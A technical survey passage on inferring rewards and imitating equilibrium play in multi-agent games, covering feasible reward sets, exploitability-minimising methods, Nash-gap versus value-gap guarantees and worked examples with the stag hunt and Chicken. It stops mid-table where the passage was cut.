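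Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier. For each player, the observer fixes the other players' policies, solves the resulting decision problem and compares the best achievable payoff with the player's current one. The Nash gap is the largest gain any one player could make by deviating alone, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. At Stag–Hare, hunter 1 could gain 2 by switching to Hare and hunter 2 could gain 1 by switching to Stag, so the gap is 2.

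This asymmetry favours IRL because an observer who already has the players' policies only needs to find rewards under which those policies pass the equilibrium check, and doesn't need to find an equilibrium.

### Fitting rewards without solving the game

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) builds a general method on this asymmetry. The payoffs are functions $u_i(x;\theta)$ of the players' strategies $x$ and unknown parameters $\theta$, such as a buyer's budget. The observed strategies are $x^\dagger$.

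1. Choose trial parameters $\theta$ and an alternative strategy $y_i$ for each player.
2. Work out what each player would gain by switching to $y_i$ while the others stayed at $x^\dagger_{-i}$, and add up the gains.
3. Find the alternatives that make this sum as large as possible. The maximum is the exploitability of $x^\dagger$. It cannot be negative, since every player could keep its present strategy, and it is zero exactly when $x^\dagger$ is a Nash equilibrium under $\theta$.
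4. Find the parameters that make the exploitability as small as possible.

In one formula, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\max_y\sum_i\left[u_i(y_i,x^\dagger_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x^\dagger;\theta)\right].$$

If any allowed parameters make $x^\dagger$ an equilibrium, the minimum is zero, and the solutions are all the parameters that do so. Goktas and colleagues describe this as a contest between a stabiliser, who picks $\theta$ to justify the observed play, and a destabiliser, who looks for profitable deviations. Their algorithm alternates small steps by the two players and averages the values of $\theta$ along the way.

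Suppose the only unknown in the stag hunt is $\theta$, the payoff each hunter gets at Stag–Stag, and the observer knows only that it lies between 0 and 10. The hunters play Stag–Stag. A hunter who switched to Hare would gain $3-\theta$, so the exploitability is $2(3-\theta)$ when $\theta$ is below 3 and zero otherwise. Every value from 3 to 10 is therefore a solution. If the search starts at 9 with no deviation under consideration, it stays there, because the destabiliser can find no profitable deviation. The true value is 4, but 9 also justifies the observed behaviour, which is all the method is meant to ensure.

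The algorithm's guarantees depend on the kind of game. When the possible gains from deviating are convex in $\theta$ (as when payoffs are linear in it) and the payoffs are concave in each player's own strategy and suitably smooth, the algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of a solution in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Finite normal-form games can meet these conditions. For Markov games, Goktas and colleagues assume a simulator that also gives how rewards and transitions respond to small changes. The number of steps is still polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, but it grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, which is ten billion at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The bound also includes a factor that becomes infinite if the players visit a state where the game never starts. This is a worst-case bound, so real runs may be much faster. For a small game with known transition probabilities, the linear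 inequalities are already efficient. The min-max version is more useful when actions are continuous or there are too many states to list.

The method was tested on 500 random examples of each of several economic games. In the market games, three buyers with fixed budgets bought two goods. The buyers treated the goods as substitutes, spent a fixed share of their budget on each, or wanted them in fixed proportions. In the other two games, two firms competed by choosing how much to produce in one game and what price to charge in the other.

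| Game | Unknown | True values recovered | Average exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, substitutes | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Market, substitutes | Budgets and preferences | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Market, fixed shares | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Market, fixed shares | Budgets and preferences | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Market, fixed proportions | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Market, fixed proportions | Budgets and preferences | 1% | 0.1949 |
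| Firms choosing quantities | Production cost | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Firms choosing prices | Production cost | 78% | 0.0011 |

In the second row, the algorithm found parameters that made the observed behaviour very nearly an equilibrium, but these were the true parameters only 12% of the time. Even the high recovery rates may be overstated, because Goktas and colleagues stopped each run as soon as its estimate came close to the true parameters, which a real observer could not do.

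### Reproducing play instead of recovering it

Observers rarely have the players' complete policies. They usually have records of play, or only summaries such as prices and total demand. For this situation, Goktas and colleagues set a different goal, which is to find a simulacrum, their term for a set of parameters together with a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game that reproduces the observations on average. This equilibrium may differ from the one the players were in, since different equilibria can produce the same records.

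The method now has to choose the policies $\pi$ as well as $\theta$. It minimises a weighted sum of the exploitability of $\pi$ and the average squared distance between simulated and real observations. Part of the task is again the hard problem of finding an equilibrium, so the guarantee is weaker. The algorithm approaches a point where small adjustments no longer reduce this sum, but the policies there may not be an equilibrium or match the data.

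The distance term is also flawed when observations are random. Suppose the real observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A perfect simulation, drawn independently, differs from it half the time, so the average squared distance is 1/2. A simulation that always produces 0.5 gets a better score of 1/4. The proof that perfect simulacra bring the total to zero therefore holds only if the observations do not vary. Otherwise, the method favours play that matches the average observation over play that reproduces the variation.

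Goktas and colleagues applied the method to the Spanish electricity market, modelled as a game between resellers who set prices for today and tomorrow and consumers who decide how much to buy. They fitted it to hourly prices and total demand, and compared its price forecasts with those of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past. The simulacrum's mean squared error was half that of ARIMA. However, the final training data ran from 2015 to 2018 and the test data from 2018 to 2020, so one year of the test data had also been used for training. Goktas and colleagues also reported the best of five runs. Since a simulacrum only has to reproduce the data, accurate forecasts would not show that the resellers and consumers had the inferred rewards or were playing a Nash equilibrium.

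## Which rewards does one observed Nash equilibrium allow?

The algorithm of Goktas and colleagues returns one set of parameters that justifies the observed behaviour, and in some of their markets it was rarely the true set. A more complete answer is the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that would justify the behaviour.

Freihaut and Ramponi define feasible rewards for Markov games. The observer knows the players' policies $\pi$ and everything about the game except the rewards. A list of reward functions $R=(R^1,\dots,R^n)$, one per player, is feasible if $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium of the game with those rewards.

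If the players are in equilibrium, the set of rewards consistent with their behaviour contains the true rewards, but it also contains a reward of zero everywhere. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, argue for keeping the whole set until the observer knows how the rewards will be used, and then choosing one member.

Each player's inequalities involve only that player's rewards, so the observed behaviour cannot show how the two players' rewards are related. An observer can combine any feasible rewards for player 1 with any feasible rewards for player 2, unless they already know that one player's gain is the other's loss, as in soccer.

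### Actions in use and actions not in use

As before, an observer only needs to check one changed action at a time. Let $\bar Q^i(s,a^i)$ be what player $i$ can expect from taking action $a^i$ in state $s$ and then returning to $\pi^i$, while the others follow their policies throughout. Player $i$'s value is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often the player takes each action:

$$V^i(s)=\sum_{a^i}\pi^i(a^i|s)\,\bar Q^i(s,a^i).$$

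In equilibrium no action can be worth more than $V^i(s)$, or the player would switch to it. Suppose a player takes one action 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. If one were worth less than the average, the other would have to be worth more, which equilibrium forbids. Both must therefore be worth exactly the average. In general,

$$\bar Q^i(s,a^i)=V^i(s)\ \text{ if } \pi^i(a^i|s)>0,\qquad \bar Q^i(s,a^i)\le V^i(s)\ \text{ if } \pi^i(a^i|s)=0.$$

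At a Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses are equally good against the other players' policies, and no unused action is better. An action that the player takes even one time in a thousand therefore constrains the reward with an equation, while an action the player never takes gives only an inequality. Barbara and colleagues show that, as a result, a very small change in a policy can abruptly change the feasible set of rewards. This is a problem for an observer who has to estimate the policies from limited data.

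### The condition in matrix form

Freihaut and Ramponi collect these conditions into a more compact form of the matrix inequality of Lin, Adams and Beling, extended from two players to any number. It has to hold for every player $i$ and every action $a^i$:

$$(\pi-\tilde\pi)(I-\gamma P\pi)^{-1}R^i\succeq 0.$$

The tables $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ serve the same purpose as $B_\pi$ and $B_{\pi|a^i}$ in the earlier version. They average over joint actions, with player $i$ either following its observed policy or taking $a^i$ for certain. The rest of the formula, $(I-\gamma P\pi)^{-1}R^i$, is the list of long-run values $Q^i$. The compact form is less convenient to compute because the table to invert has one row per pair of state and joint action, while the table in the earlier version has one row per state.

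### An explicit formula for pure equilibria

The matrix condition lets an observer test a proposed reward function. For pure equilibria, Freihaut and Ramponi also give a formula that generates feasible rewards directly. If the other players keep to their equilibrium actions, player $i$'s reward is

$$R^i(s,a)=V^i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^i(s')-A^i(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\pi^i(a^i|s)=0].$$

The observer may choose any numbers for $V^i$, which become the player's values in equilibrium. The first two terms equal the difference between the value of the current state and the discounted value of the next state. $A^i(s,a)$, which must be zero or more, is the loss from deviating once. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss applies only to actions that the player does not use.

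In the daily stag hunt with $\gamma=0.9$, Hare–Hare is worth 20 to each hunter, so the formula gives a reward of $20-0.9\times20=2$ for hunting hare. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 2 less than by hunting hare, so the reward for hunting stag alone is 0. These are the true payoffs, but other choices of $V^i$ and $A^i$ fit the observed equilibrium just as well.

Suppose the hunters spend alternate days in an eastern and a western valley, and hunt hare in both. If a hunter's value is 20 in each valley, the reward is 2 every day. If it is 30 in the east and 10 in the west, the rewards are $30-9=21$ in the east and $10-27=-17$ in the west. The hunters' actions don't affect which valley comes next, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour whether they like the valleys equally or dislike the western one, and the same would be true with a single hunter.

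A second source of ambiguity arises only with several players. The formula covers the cases where everybody else keeps to the equilibrium, and player $i$'s rewards in all other cases can be anything. (Freihaut and Ramponi print the formula for every joint action, but their own definition does not restrict the rewards when others deviate. Applied there too, the formula would rule out the true stag hunt, because it would require the payoffs of 4 and 3 against a stag-hunting partner both to equal 2.)

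This ambiguity grows quickly with the number of players. If each player has two actions, a pure equilibrium restricts two of each player's four payoffs in a two-player game, but only two of 1,024 in a ten-player game.

### What the hunters reveal

Write $R(S,H)$ for a hunter's payoff from hunting stag while the partner hunts hare, and similarly for the other three combinations. Each of the stag hunt's equilibria gives the observer one condition per hunter:

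| Observed equilibrium | Condition on each hunter's payoffs | With the true payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stag–Stag | $R(S,S)\ge R(H,S)$ | $4\ge3$ |
| Hare–Hare | $R(H,H)\ge R(S,H)$ | $2\ge0$ |
| Mixed | $\tfrac23R(S,S)+\tfrac13R(S,H)=\tfrac23R(H,S)+\tfrac13R(H,H)$ | $\tfrac83=\tfrac83$ |

The payoffs $R(S,S)$ and $R(H,S)$ do not appear in the condition for Hare–Hare, because neither hunter ever has a partner who hunts stag. The payoff for catching a stag together could therefore be very high or very low.

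Suppose the observer guesses three of the four payoffs correctly but thinks that a hunter who goes after hare while the partner hunts stag gets 5 instead of 3:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hare–Hare is still an equilibrium, so these rewards are feasible. But hare is now better whatever the partner does, so Stag–Stag is no longer an equilibrium and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, someone who sees two suspects confess can't tell from that alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because their behaviour gives the same kind of inequality and fits both games equally well.

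Anyone who wants to help the hunters needs to know which game they are playing. In a stag hunt, they might only need a reason to trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would abandon the stag even if certain that the other would hunt it, so helping them would require changing the payoffs.

Such mistakes are common within the feasible set. If an observer chose feasible payoffs uniformly at random between fixed limits, each hunter would have an even chance of preferring stag when the partner hunts stag. Both would prefer it only a quarter of the time, so the inferred game would lack the stag hunt's better equilibrium three-quarters of the time.

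Feasible rewards can also add equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example for an observer who sees Stag–Stag:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here a hunter whose partner hunts stag is indifferent, and a hunter whose partner hunts hare strongly prefers stag. Stag–Hare and Hare–Stag are therefore equilibria, although neither is one in the true game. This example depends on the tie, because in a two-by-two game without ties, the only possible pure equilibrium besides the observed one is the outcome where both players switch actions. Someone who re-solves the inferred game may find one of the false equilibria, and the consequences depend on the true rewards.

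### What the mixed equilibrium reveals

The mixed equilibrium gives one equation per hunter, and this time all four payoffs appear in it. Rearranging gives

$$2\,[R(S,S)-R(H,S)]=R(H,H)-R(S,H).$$

The left side is twice what a hunter gains by matching a stag-hunting partner, and the right side is what the hunter gains by matching a hare-hunting partner. In the true game, the gains are 1 and 2. The equation rules out the prisoner's dilemma above, where a hunter loses 1 by matching a stag-hunting partner and gains 2 by matching a hare-hunting one.

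However, the equation also holds if both gains are negative. Suppose that a hunter gets 3 for Stag–Stag, 4 for hare against stag, 2 for stag against hare and 0 for Hare–Hare. Stag and hare are still worth 8/3 each when the partner hunts stag two times in three, so the observer would see the same mixed behaviour. But each hunter wants to do the opposite of the other, so the pure equilibria are Stag–Hare and Hare–Stag.

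The observer could even assign the true payoffs to one hunter and the reversed payoffs to the other. The first hunter would then want to match the second, the second would want to differ from the first, and the mixed equilibrium would be the only equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium determines the relative size of the two gains, unless both are zero, but not whether each hunter wants to match the partner or differ.

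### Solving one player at a time

The separate conditions for each player suggest a practical shortcut, which, like the min-max method of Goktas and colleagues, avoids solving a game for every trial reward. Fu and colleagues call it the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction:

1. Estimate every player's policy from the record of play, for example by behaviour cloning. (A payoff table does not need this step.)
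2. Choose a player and fix the policies of all the others, which leaves an induced decision problem.
3. Apply a single-agent IRL method to that problem.
4. Repeat for each player and put the inferred rewards together.

The observer models the other players' policies explicitly instead of treating those players as an unexplained part of the environment. This approach also allows the game to have more than one equilibrium.

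The single-agent method has to meet a condition that Fu and colleagues call utility matching. Let $\pi^E$ be the expert's policy, and let $\hat R$ be the inferred reward. Every policy $\pi$ that is optimal under $\hat R$ must earn almost as much as the expert, and almost no more, whichever reward in some agreed class is the true one:

$$|R(\pi)-R(\pi^E)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every reward } R \text{ in the class}.$$

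Here $R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of $\pi$ under $R$. A reward of zero everywhere generally fails this test because it makes every policy optimal, including some that behave nothing like the expert.

In any Markov game, if utility matching holds in every player's induced problem, the observed policies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium under the inferred rewards. If a policy is optimal for player $i$ under $\hat R^i$ while the others keep to their observed policies, then by utility matching the expert's return is within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's return under every reward in the class, including $\hat R^i$. The expert is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of a best response, and the same argument applies to each player.

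Errors in step 1 can weaken this result. Fu and colleagues' bound on the extra error grows with the number of players and with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. For two players with rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, a cloned policy whose action probabilities are off by one percentage point could change a player's return by up to 2, out of a maximum of 10.

Suppose each of $N$ players optimises its inferred reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the resulting policies. A second theorem shows that, in a normal-form game, if the observed policies were a $\delta$-equilibrium under the true rewards, then $\hat\pi$ is a $(2N\varepsilon+\delta)$-equilibrium under the true rewards. For two players observed in an exact equilibrium, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, neither could gain more than 0.04 by deviating from $\hat\pi$.

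The proof replaces the experts' policies with the learned ones, one player at a time. Each replacement changes anyone's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, as long as the reward class includes every average a player could face. In a Markov game, a replacement also changes which states the others encounter, so this argument fails. Fu and colleagues can extend the guarantee only to games where players do not influence one another's transitions, which excludes soccer and most other games with physical movement.

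Utility matching is also harder when players randomise. In the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, a hunter plays Stag with probability 2/3. The induced problem has an optimal policy that always plays Stag or always plays Hare, whatever reward the observer infers. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that policy's return differs from the hunter's by at least 1/3 under some reward in the class, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1/3. Maximum-entropy methods, which Fu and colleagues suggest, can reproduce the mixture, but they model a player who chooses the better action more often than the worse one, though not always.

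### Why only one row comes back

Player $i$'s induced problem contains only the average reward for each of player $i$'s own actions. These averages form a single row or column of the payoff table if the other players use pure strategies, and a weighted combination of several if they randomise. A single-agent method cannot separate this combination into its parts, and it can determine the averages only up to the ambiguity that single-agent IRL always leaves in a reward.

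After watching Hare–Hare, the method might give each hunter 1 for hare and 0 for stag, whatever the partner does. Hare–Hare is the only equilibrium of this game, so the inferred rewards predict the observed behaviour perfectly. However, they omit how each hunter's payoff depends on the other's choice. If hunter 2 began to hunt stag every day, these rewards would predict that hunter 1 would stay with hare, earning 3 under the true rewards when 4 was available.

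### Keep-Away

Fu and colleagues tested the method on Keep-Away, a game with continuous movement in which an agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. The agent's reward depends on its distance from the landmark. The adversary has roughly the opposite interest and a small added incentive to stay near the landmark. The experts were neural networks trained against each other until they converged.

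The comparison included behaviour cloning and MA-GAIL, a multi-agent imitation method that trains policies until a classifier cannot reliably distinguish their behaviour from the experts'. The main measure was the Nash gap (also called regret) under the true rewards. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Policies | Largest regret | Agent's return | Adversary's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
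| Random | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| One player at a time | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |

All three learning methods had tiny regrets compared with random play, and Fu and colleagues consider them roughly equivalent. This is encouraging because Keep-Away is a Markov game, so the stronger theorem does not apply to it. But the agent trained on the inferred rewards earned a noticeably lower return than the expert agent, and its return varied much more between runs than under the other methods.

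Low regret and a poor return can occur together for at least two reasons. The policies may have been close to a different equilibrium that was worse for the agent. Or the regret may have been higher than estimated, because Fu and colleagues measured it by letting each player improve its policy gradually, which can miss a better policy that is very different from the current one. Either way, the experiment tested whether the rewards led to stable behaviour, not whether they resembled the true rewards.

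### Chicken

A smaller experiment did compare the rewards. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach an intersection, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both go straight, they crash. (The published table has the 1 and −1 the wrong way round, but the accompanying description gives these payoffs.)

| | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Straight |
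|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1: Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is an anti-coordination game, since each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. It has two pure equilibria, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. Fu and colleagues showed their algorithm the equilibrium in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, and it inferred these rewards:

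| | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Swerve** | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| **Driver 1: Straight** | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

The behaviour that follows from these rewards matches the demonstration exactly and has zero regret. But under these rewards, driver 1 likes swerving for its own sake, and driver 2 likes going straight. Both get their highest possible payoff at the observed outcome, so the inferred game is cooperative, although the original was an anti-coordination game.

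The equilibrium conditions compare each driver's payoffs only for the other driver's observed action. Driver 1 always faces a driver who goes straight, so the behaviour shows only that swerving is at least as good for driver 1 as crashing. It doesn't show that driver 1 would rather go straight if driver 2 swerved. Driver 2 always faces a driver who swerves, so the crash doesn't enter driver 2's condition at all. The observed behaviour would still be an equilibrium if driver 2's payoff for crashing were 100.

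Barbara and colleagues mention symmetry as one kind of information that an observer can add to the feasible set, and it would have helped with the two drivers. If the observer knew that both drivers had the same payoffs with the roles exchanged, driver 1's behaviour would show what either driver prefers when the other goes straight, and driver 2's would show what either prefers when the other swerves. Apart from possible ties, the observer could then conclude that each driver prefers to do the opposite of the other. Symmetry does not help with Hare–Hare, because both hunters face a hare-hunting partner and so reveal the same preference.

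Fu and colleagues propose a demanding test of whether a reward remains useful when the other players change. They call a reward player-agnostic if, whatever policies the others adopt, the best payoff a player can achieve is nearly the same as under the true reward. The rewards inferred for Chicken fail this test. Fu and colleagues had more success with auctions, where the observer already knew the rules and only had to infer how much each bidder valued the item.

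### Very large populations

Researchers also hold the other agents' behaviour fixed when there are too many agents to consider individually. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population over the possible states, such as the share of drivers on each road. One driver has a negligible effect on this distribution. An equilibrium is a policy $\pi$ and a distribution $\mu$ such that $\pi$ is optimal given $\mu$, and the distribution stays at $\mu$ if everyone follows $\pi$. With many agents, this approximates a Nash equilibrium.

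Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, assume that the observer knows the experts' distribution $\mu_E$, which the observer could learn from a long enough record of their movements. They keep $\mu_E$ fixed and look for a policy that preserves it and reproduces the experts' average behaviour, as measured by a set of features. Many policies might do this, so they choose the most random one. Their method allows the game to have several equilibria, because it only requires that the experts were in one of them.

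Their reward function can be non-linear. In a simulated traffic game, the policy recovered with a non-linear reward had less than a tenth of the error of one recovered with a linear reward of similar size. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, fix the crowd in the same way but measure success by the long-run average reward, without discounting. They recovered policies close to the experts' in simulations of the spread of malware and of consumer choice.

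*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) gives a practical reason for using the observed crowd. Otherwise, each trial reward would produce its own crowd, which would in turn change the best policy, and this circular dependence leaves no direct formula for the distribution.

In these models, a driver's reward $r(x,a,\mu)$ depends on the driver's state $x$, the driver's action $a$ and the distribution of traffic $\mu$, but the observer sees choices only at the equilibrium distribution $\mu_E$. If a new bridge moved half the traffic elsewhere, predictions about how drivers would respond would depend on the assumed form of the reward function.

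## What goes wrong when equilibria have different values?

An observer usually infers rewards to use them, for example to predict how the players would act elsewhere or to train new players. This requires re-solving the game, which means computing an equilibrium under the inferred rewards. If there are several equilibria, the solver may return one other than the one observed. This is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game with correct rewards, but in other games the choice of equilibrium matters. Wrong rewards can also add equilibria that the true game does not have.

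### Interchangeable equilibria

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give player 1 the same value, $v$. They are also interchangeable, meaning that if $\pi$ and $\sigma$ are both equilibria, then so is $(\sigma^1, \pi^2)$, which combines player 1's policy from $\sigma$ with player 2's policy from $\pi$. Player 1 cannot get more than $v$ against $\pi^2$ because $\pi$ is an equilibrium, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below $v$ against $\sigma^1$ because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium. Player 1 therefore gets exactly $v$ under $(\sigma^1, \pi^2)$, and neither player can do better by deviating.

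So two soccer players who learned different equilibria could meet for the first time and still be in equilibrium. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) add that the set of equilibria in a zero-sum game is convex, so a blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

Neither property holds in the stag hunt. A hunter from a Stag–Stag pair who meets one from a Hare–Hare pair gets nothing. Averaging the two equilibria also fails. Suppose half of an observer's recordings show Stag–Stag and half show Hare–Hare, and the observer clones each hunter's average behaviour. Each clone hunts stag half the time, independently of the other, and earns 2.25 on average. Either clone could earn 2.5 by always hunting hare if the other did not change, so the clones are not in equilibrium even though every recording shows an equilibrium.

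### Equal value without equilibrium

Single-agent imitation is usually judged by the value gap, which is how much worse the learner does than the expert. With several agents, researchers take the largest shortfall of any agent:

$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi)=\max_i\left[V^i(\pi^E)-V^i(\pi)\right].$$

The Nash gap instead compares the learned policies with what one agent could get by abandoning them:

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\tilde\pi^i}\left[V^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-V^i(\pi)\right].$$

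The experts do not appear in this formula, so the gap is zero at any Nash equilibrium, whether or not the experts played it. (Papers on zero-sum games often add the two players' possible gains instead of taking the larger, which at most doubles the number.)

Suppose the experts are hunters at Hare–Hare, who get 2 each. The two measures rank possible imitations differently:

| Learned behaviour | Values | Value gap | Nash gap |
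|---|---|---|---|
| Hare–Hare | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each hunts stag one time in three | 2, 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Stag–Stag | 4, 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Stag–Hare | 0, 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, both hunters earn what the experts earn, but each could get 7/3 by always hunting hare. Matching the experts' value therefore does not imply equilibrium play. Learners can also play an equilibrium without matching the experts' value. If the experts played Stag–Stag and the learners played Hare–Hare, the Nash gap would be zero, but each learner would get 2 less than the experts.

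### What the experts would have done

In the second row, an observer could notice that the learners behave differently from the experts. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that the Nash gap can be large even when an observer could not tell the learners from the experts in any recording.

A mediator recommends actions to a group, as an app does when it gives drivers routes. Suppose a new version of the app learns from an earlier one. If drivers always obey, a small value gap between the two versions keeps them about as well off as before. If they can ignore the app, the relevant measure is regret, the most that any driver could gain by disobeying. When the recommendations to different drivers are independent, zero regret means that they form a Nash equilibrium.

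Tang and colleagues split a driver's gain from disobeying the learned app into three parts: the ordinary value gap, what the driver would have gained by disobeying the old app, and the difference in how the two apps would direct the other drivers after the deviation. Recordings of obedient drivers may contain no information about the third part.

For example, suppose the same two suspects face the prisoner's dilemma every day, with $\gamma=0.9$, and the state records whether anyone has ever confessed. The experts keep quiet until someone confesses, and both confess forever afterwards. Keeping quiet is worth 30 to each. A suspect who confesses first gets 4 that day and 1 a day after that, worth $4+9=13$ in total, so the experts are in equilibrium.

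The recordings show only silence, so a learner who copies them perfectly has no evidence about what to do after a confession and may well go on keeping quiet. Its value gap is zero. But if it always keeps quiet, its partner can confess every day and get 40 instead of 30, so the Nash gap is 10. The learner has not copied the threat that deterred the experts from confessing.

In Tang and colleagues' construction, the learner takes the same joint actions as the experts, equally often, in every state the experts visit, but the regret grows in proportion to the length of the game, $H$. They conclude that value is "easy" because the usual single-agent methods, applied to all the agents jointly, keep the value gap small, and that regret is "hard" because these methods guarantee nothing about it.

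A guarantee becomes possible if the experts visit every state at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time. If $\epsilon$ is the average imitation error and $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong step can cause when the experts take over afterwards, cloning has a regret gap of order $\epsilon uH/\beta$. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to the joint policy has a better bound than cloning on the single-agent value gap, but the same bound on the regret gap, because a learner cannot find out by practising in the environment what the experts would do in a state they never reach. The factor $1/\beta$ can be very large, since the experts may visit a state they avoid only once in a million steps.

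Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that remove the factor $1/\beta$. MALICE gives more weight to recordings of states that a deviating agent would visit often, but it still needs some recordings of every state. BLADES asks the experts what they would do in the states that deviations lead to. Both algorithms check every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states.

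### The same problem in zero-sum games

Unvisited states remain a problem even when all equilibria have the same value, as they do in two-player zero-sum Markov games. For these games, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that for every method that learns only from recordings, there is a game in which the expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. Neither unlimited data nor knowledge of the transition probabilities removes this bound.

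The positive result for cloning depends on a ratio, $\mathcal{C}$, which compares how often a player would visit a state when exploiting the learned policies with how often the experts visited it. If the ratio is finite, the bound on the Nash gap shrinks in proportion to $\mathcal{C}/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of recordings. If exploitation leads to a state that the experts never visited, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

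This left open whether it would be enough to cover the states that a player could reach by a best response to the experts themselves. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* shows that it is not, using a three-state game. Player 2 first chooses between a safe state with no reward and a contest that is worth 1 to player 1 if both play it well. An expert player 2 always chooses the safe state, so the recordings never show how player 1 should play the contest. Entering the contest is a mistake against an expert, but player 2 can gain by entering it against a clone that plays it badly. In a game of $H$ steps, every method that uses only recordings can have an expected Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$.

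The same paper shows that cloning is close to the best method that learns only from recordings. When coverage is finite, the number of recordings cloning needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a target gap of $\varepsilon$, and no other such method can improve on that rate.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* introduced MURMAIL, which trains an opponent to seek out states where the learner differs most from the expert, then asks the expert what to do there. It needs no coverage assumption, but its bound on the number of questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target Nash gap, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by 256. In simulations, MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap in a game where behaviour cloning failed completely, while cloning could be more efficient in games with good coverage. A later paper's method, MAIL-WARM, first learns how to reach each state and then collects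 the experts' answers. Its bound grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the gap multiplies it by 4. Both methods assume that experts will answer questions about situations they would never get into.

### When a small error is enough

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) covers general games with any number of players. It shows that if the experts visit every state, and the learner matches how often each joint action occurs in each state, then the learner has the experts' policies and the Nash gap is zero. Matching only how often each state occurs is not enough. In the paper's three-state example, two cooperating players can visit the states exactly as often as the experts do while choosing a mismatched pair of actions. They lose 1 per step while the experts gain 2/3, so the Nash gap is at least $\tfrac{5/3}{1-\gamma}$, or about 16.7 when $\gamma=0.9$.

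Real imitation is never perfect, and here a strong assumption helps. Suppose each expert's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response whatever the others do, like confessing in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With $n$ players, rewards between −1 and 1 and an average cloning error of $\epsilon$, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi)\le\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

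For two players with $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 4, while the largest possible gap is 20. Dominance helps because an error in one player's policy does not change what is best for the others. The stag hunt has no dominant policies. If a partner's true probability of hunting stag is 2/3, a small error in the estimate can switch a hunter's best response from always stag to always hare. Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to games like this by adding a term for how far best responses can move, but in some games that term reaches its maximum for any error above zero.

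### A counterexample for inferred rewards

An observer can try to use inferred rewards to work out sensible behaviour for states that the experts never visited. Freihaut and Ramponi show that this can fail even when the observer knows the experts' policies in every state and all the transition probabilities.

In the game, two players each choose $a_1$ or $a_2$ in a starting state $s_0$. If both choose $a_1$, they move to $s_1$; if both choose $a_2$, they move to $s_3$; and if they choose differently, they move to $s_2$. They then stay there forever, and their later actions have no effect. Both players want to coordinate, but player 1 prefers $a_1$ and player 2 prefers $a_2$.

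Both experts choose $a_1$. The table gives the true rewards and a set of feasible rewards that an observer might infer. The first number in each pair is player 1's. When $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every later step is worth $0.9\times10=9$, so each total is the first-step reward plus 9, 0 or $-9$.

| Actions (player 1, player 2) | True first reward | True later reward | True total | Inferred first reward | Inferred later reward | Inferred total |
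|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
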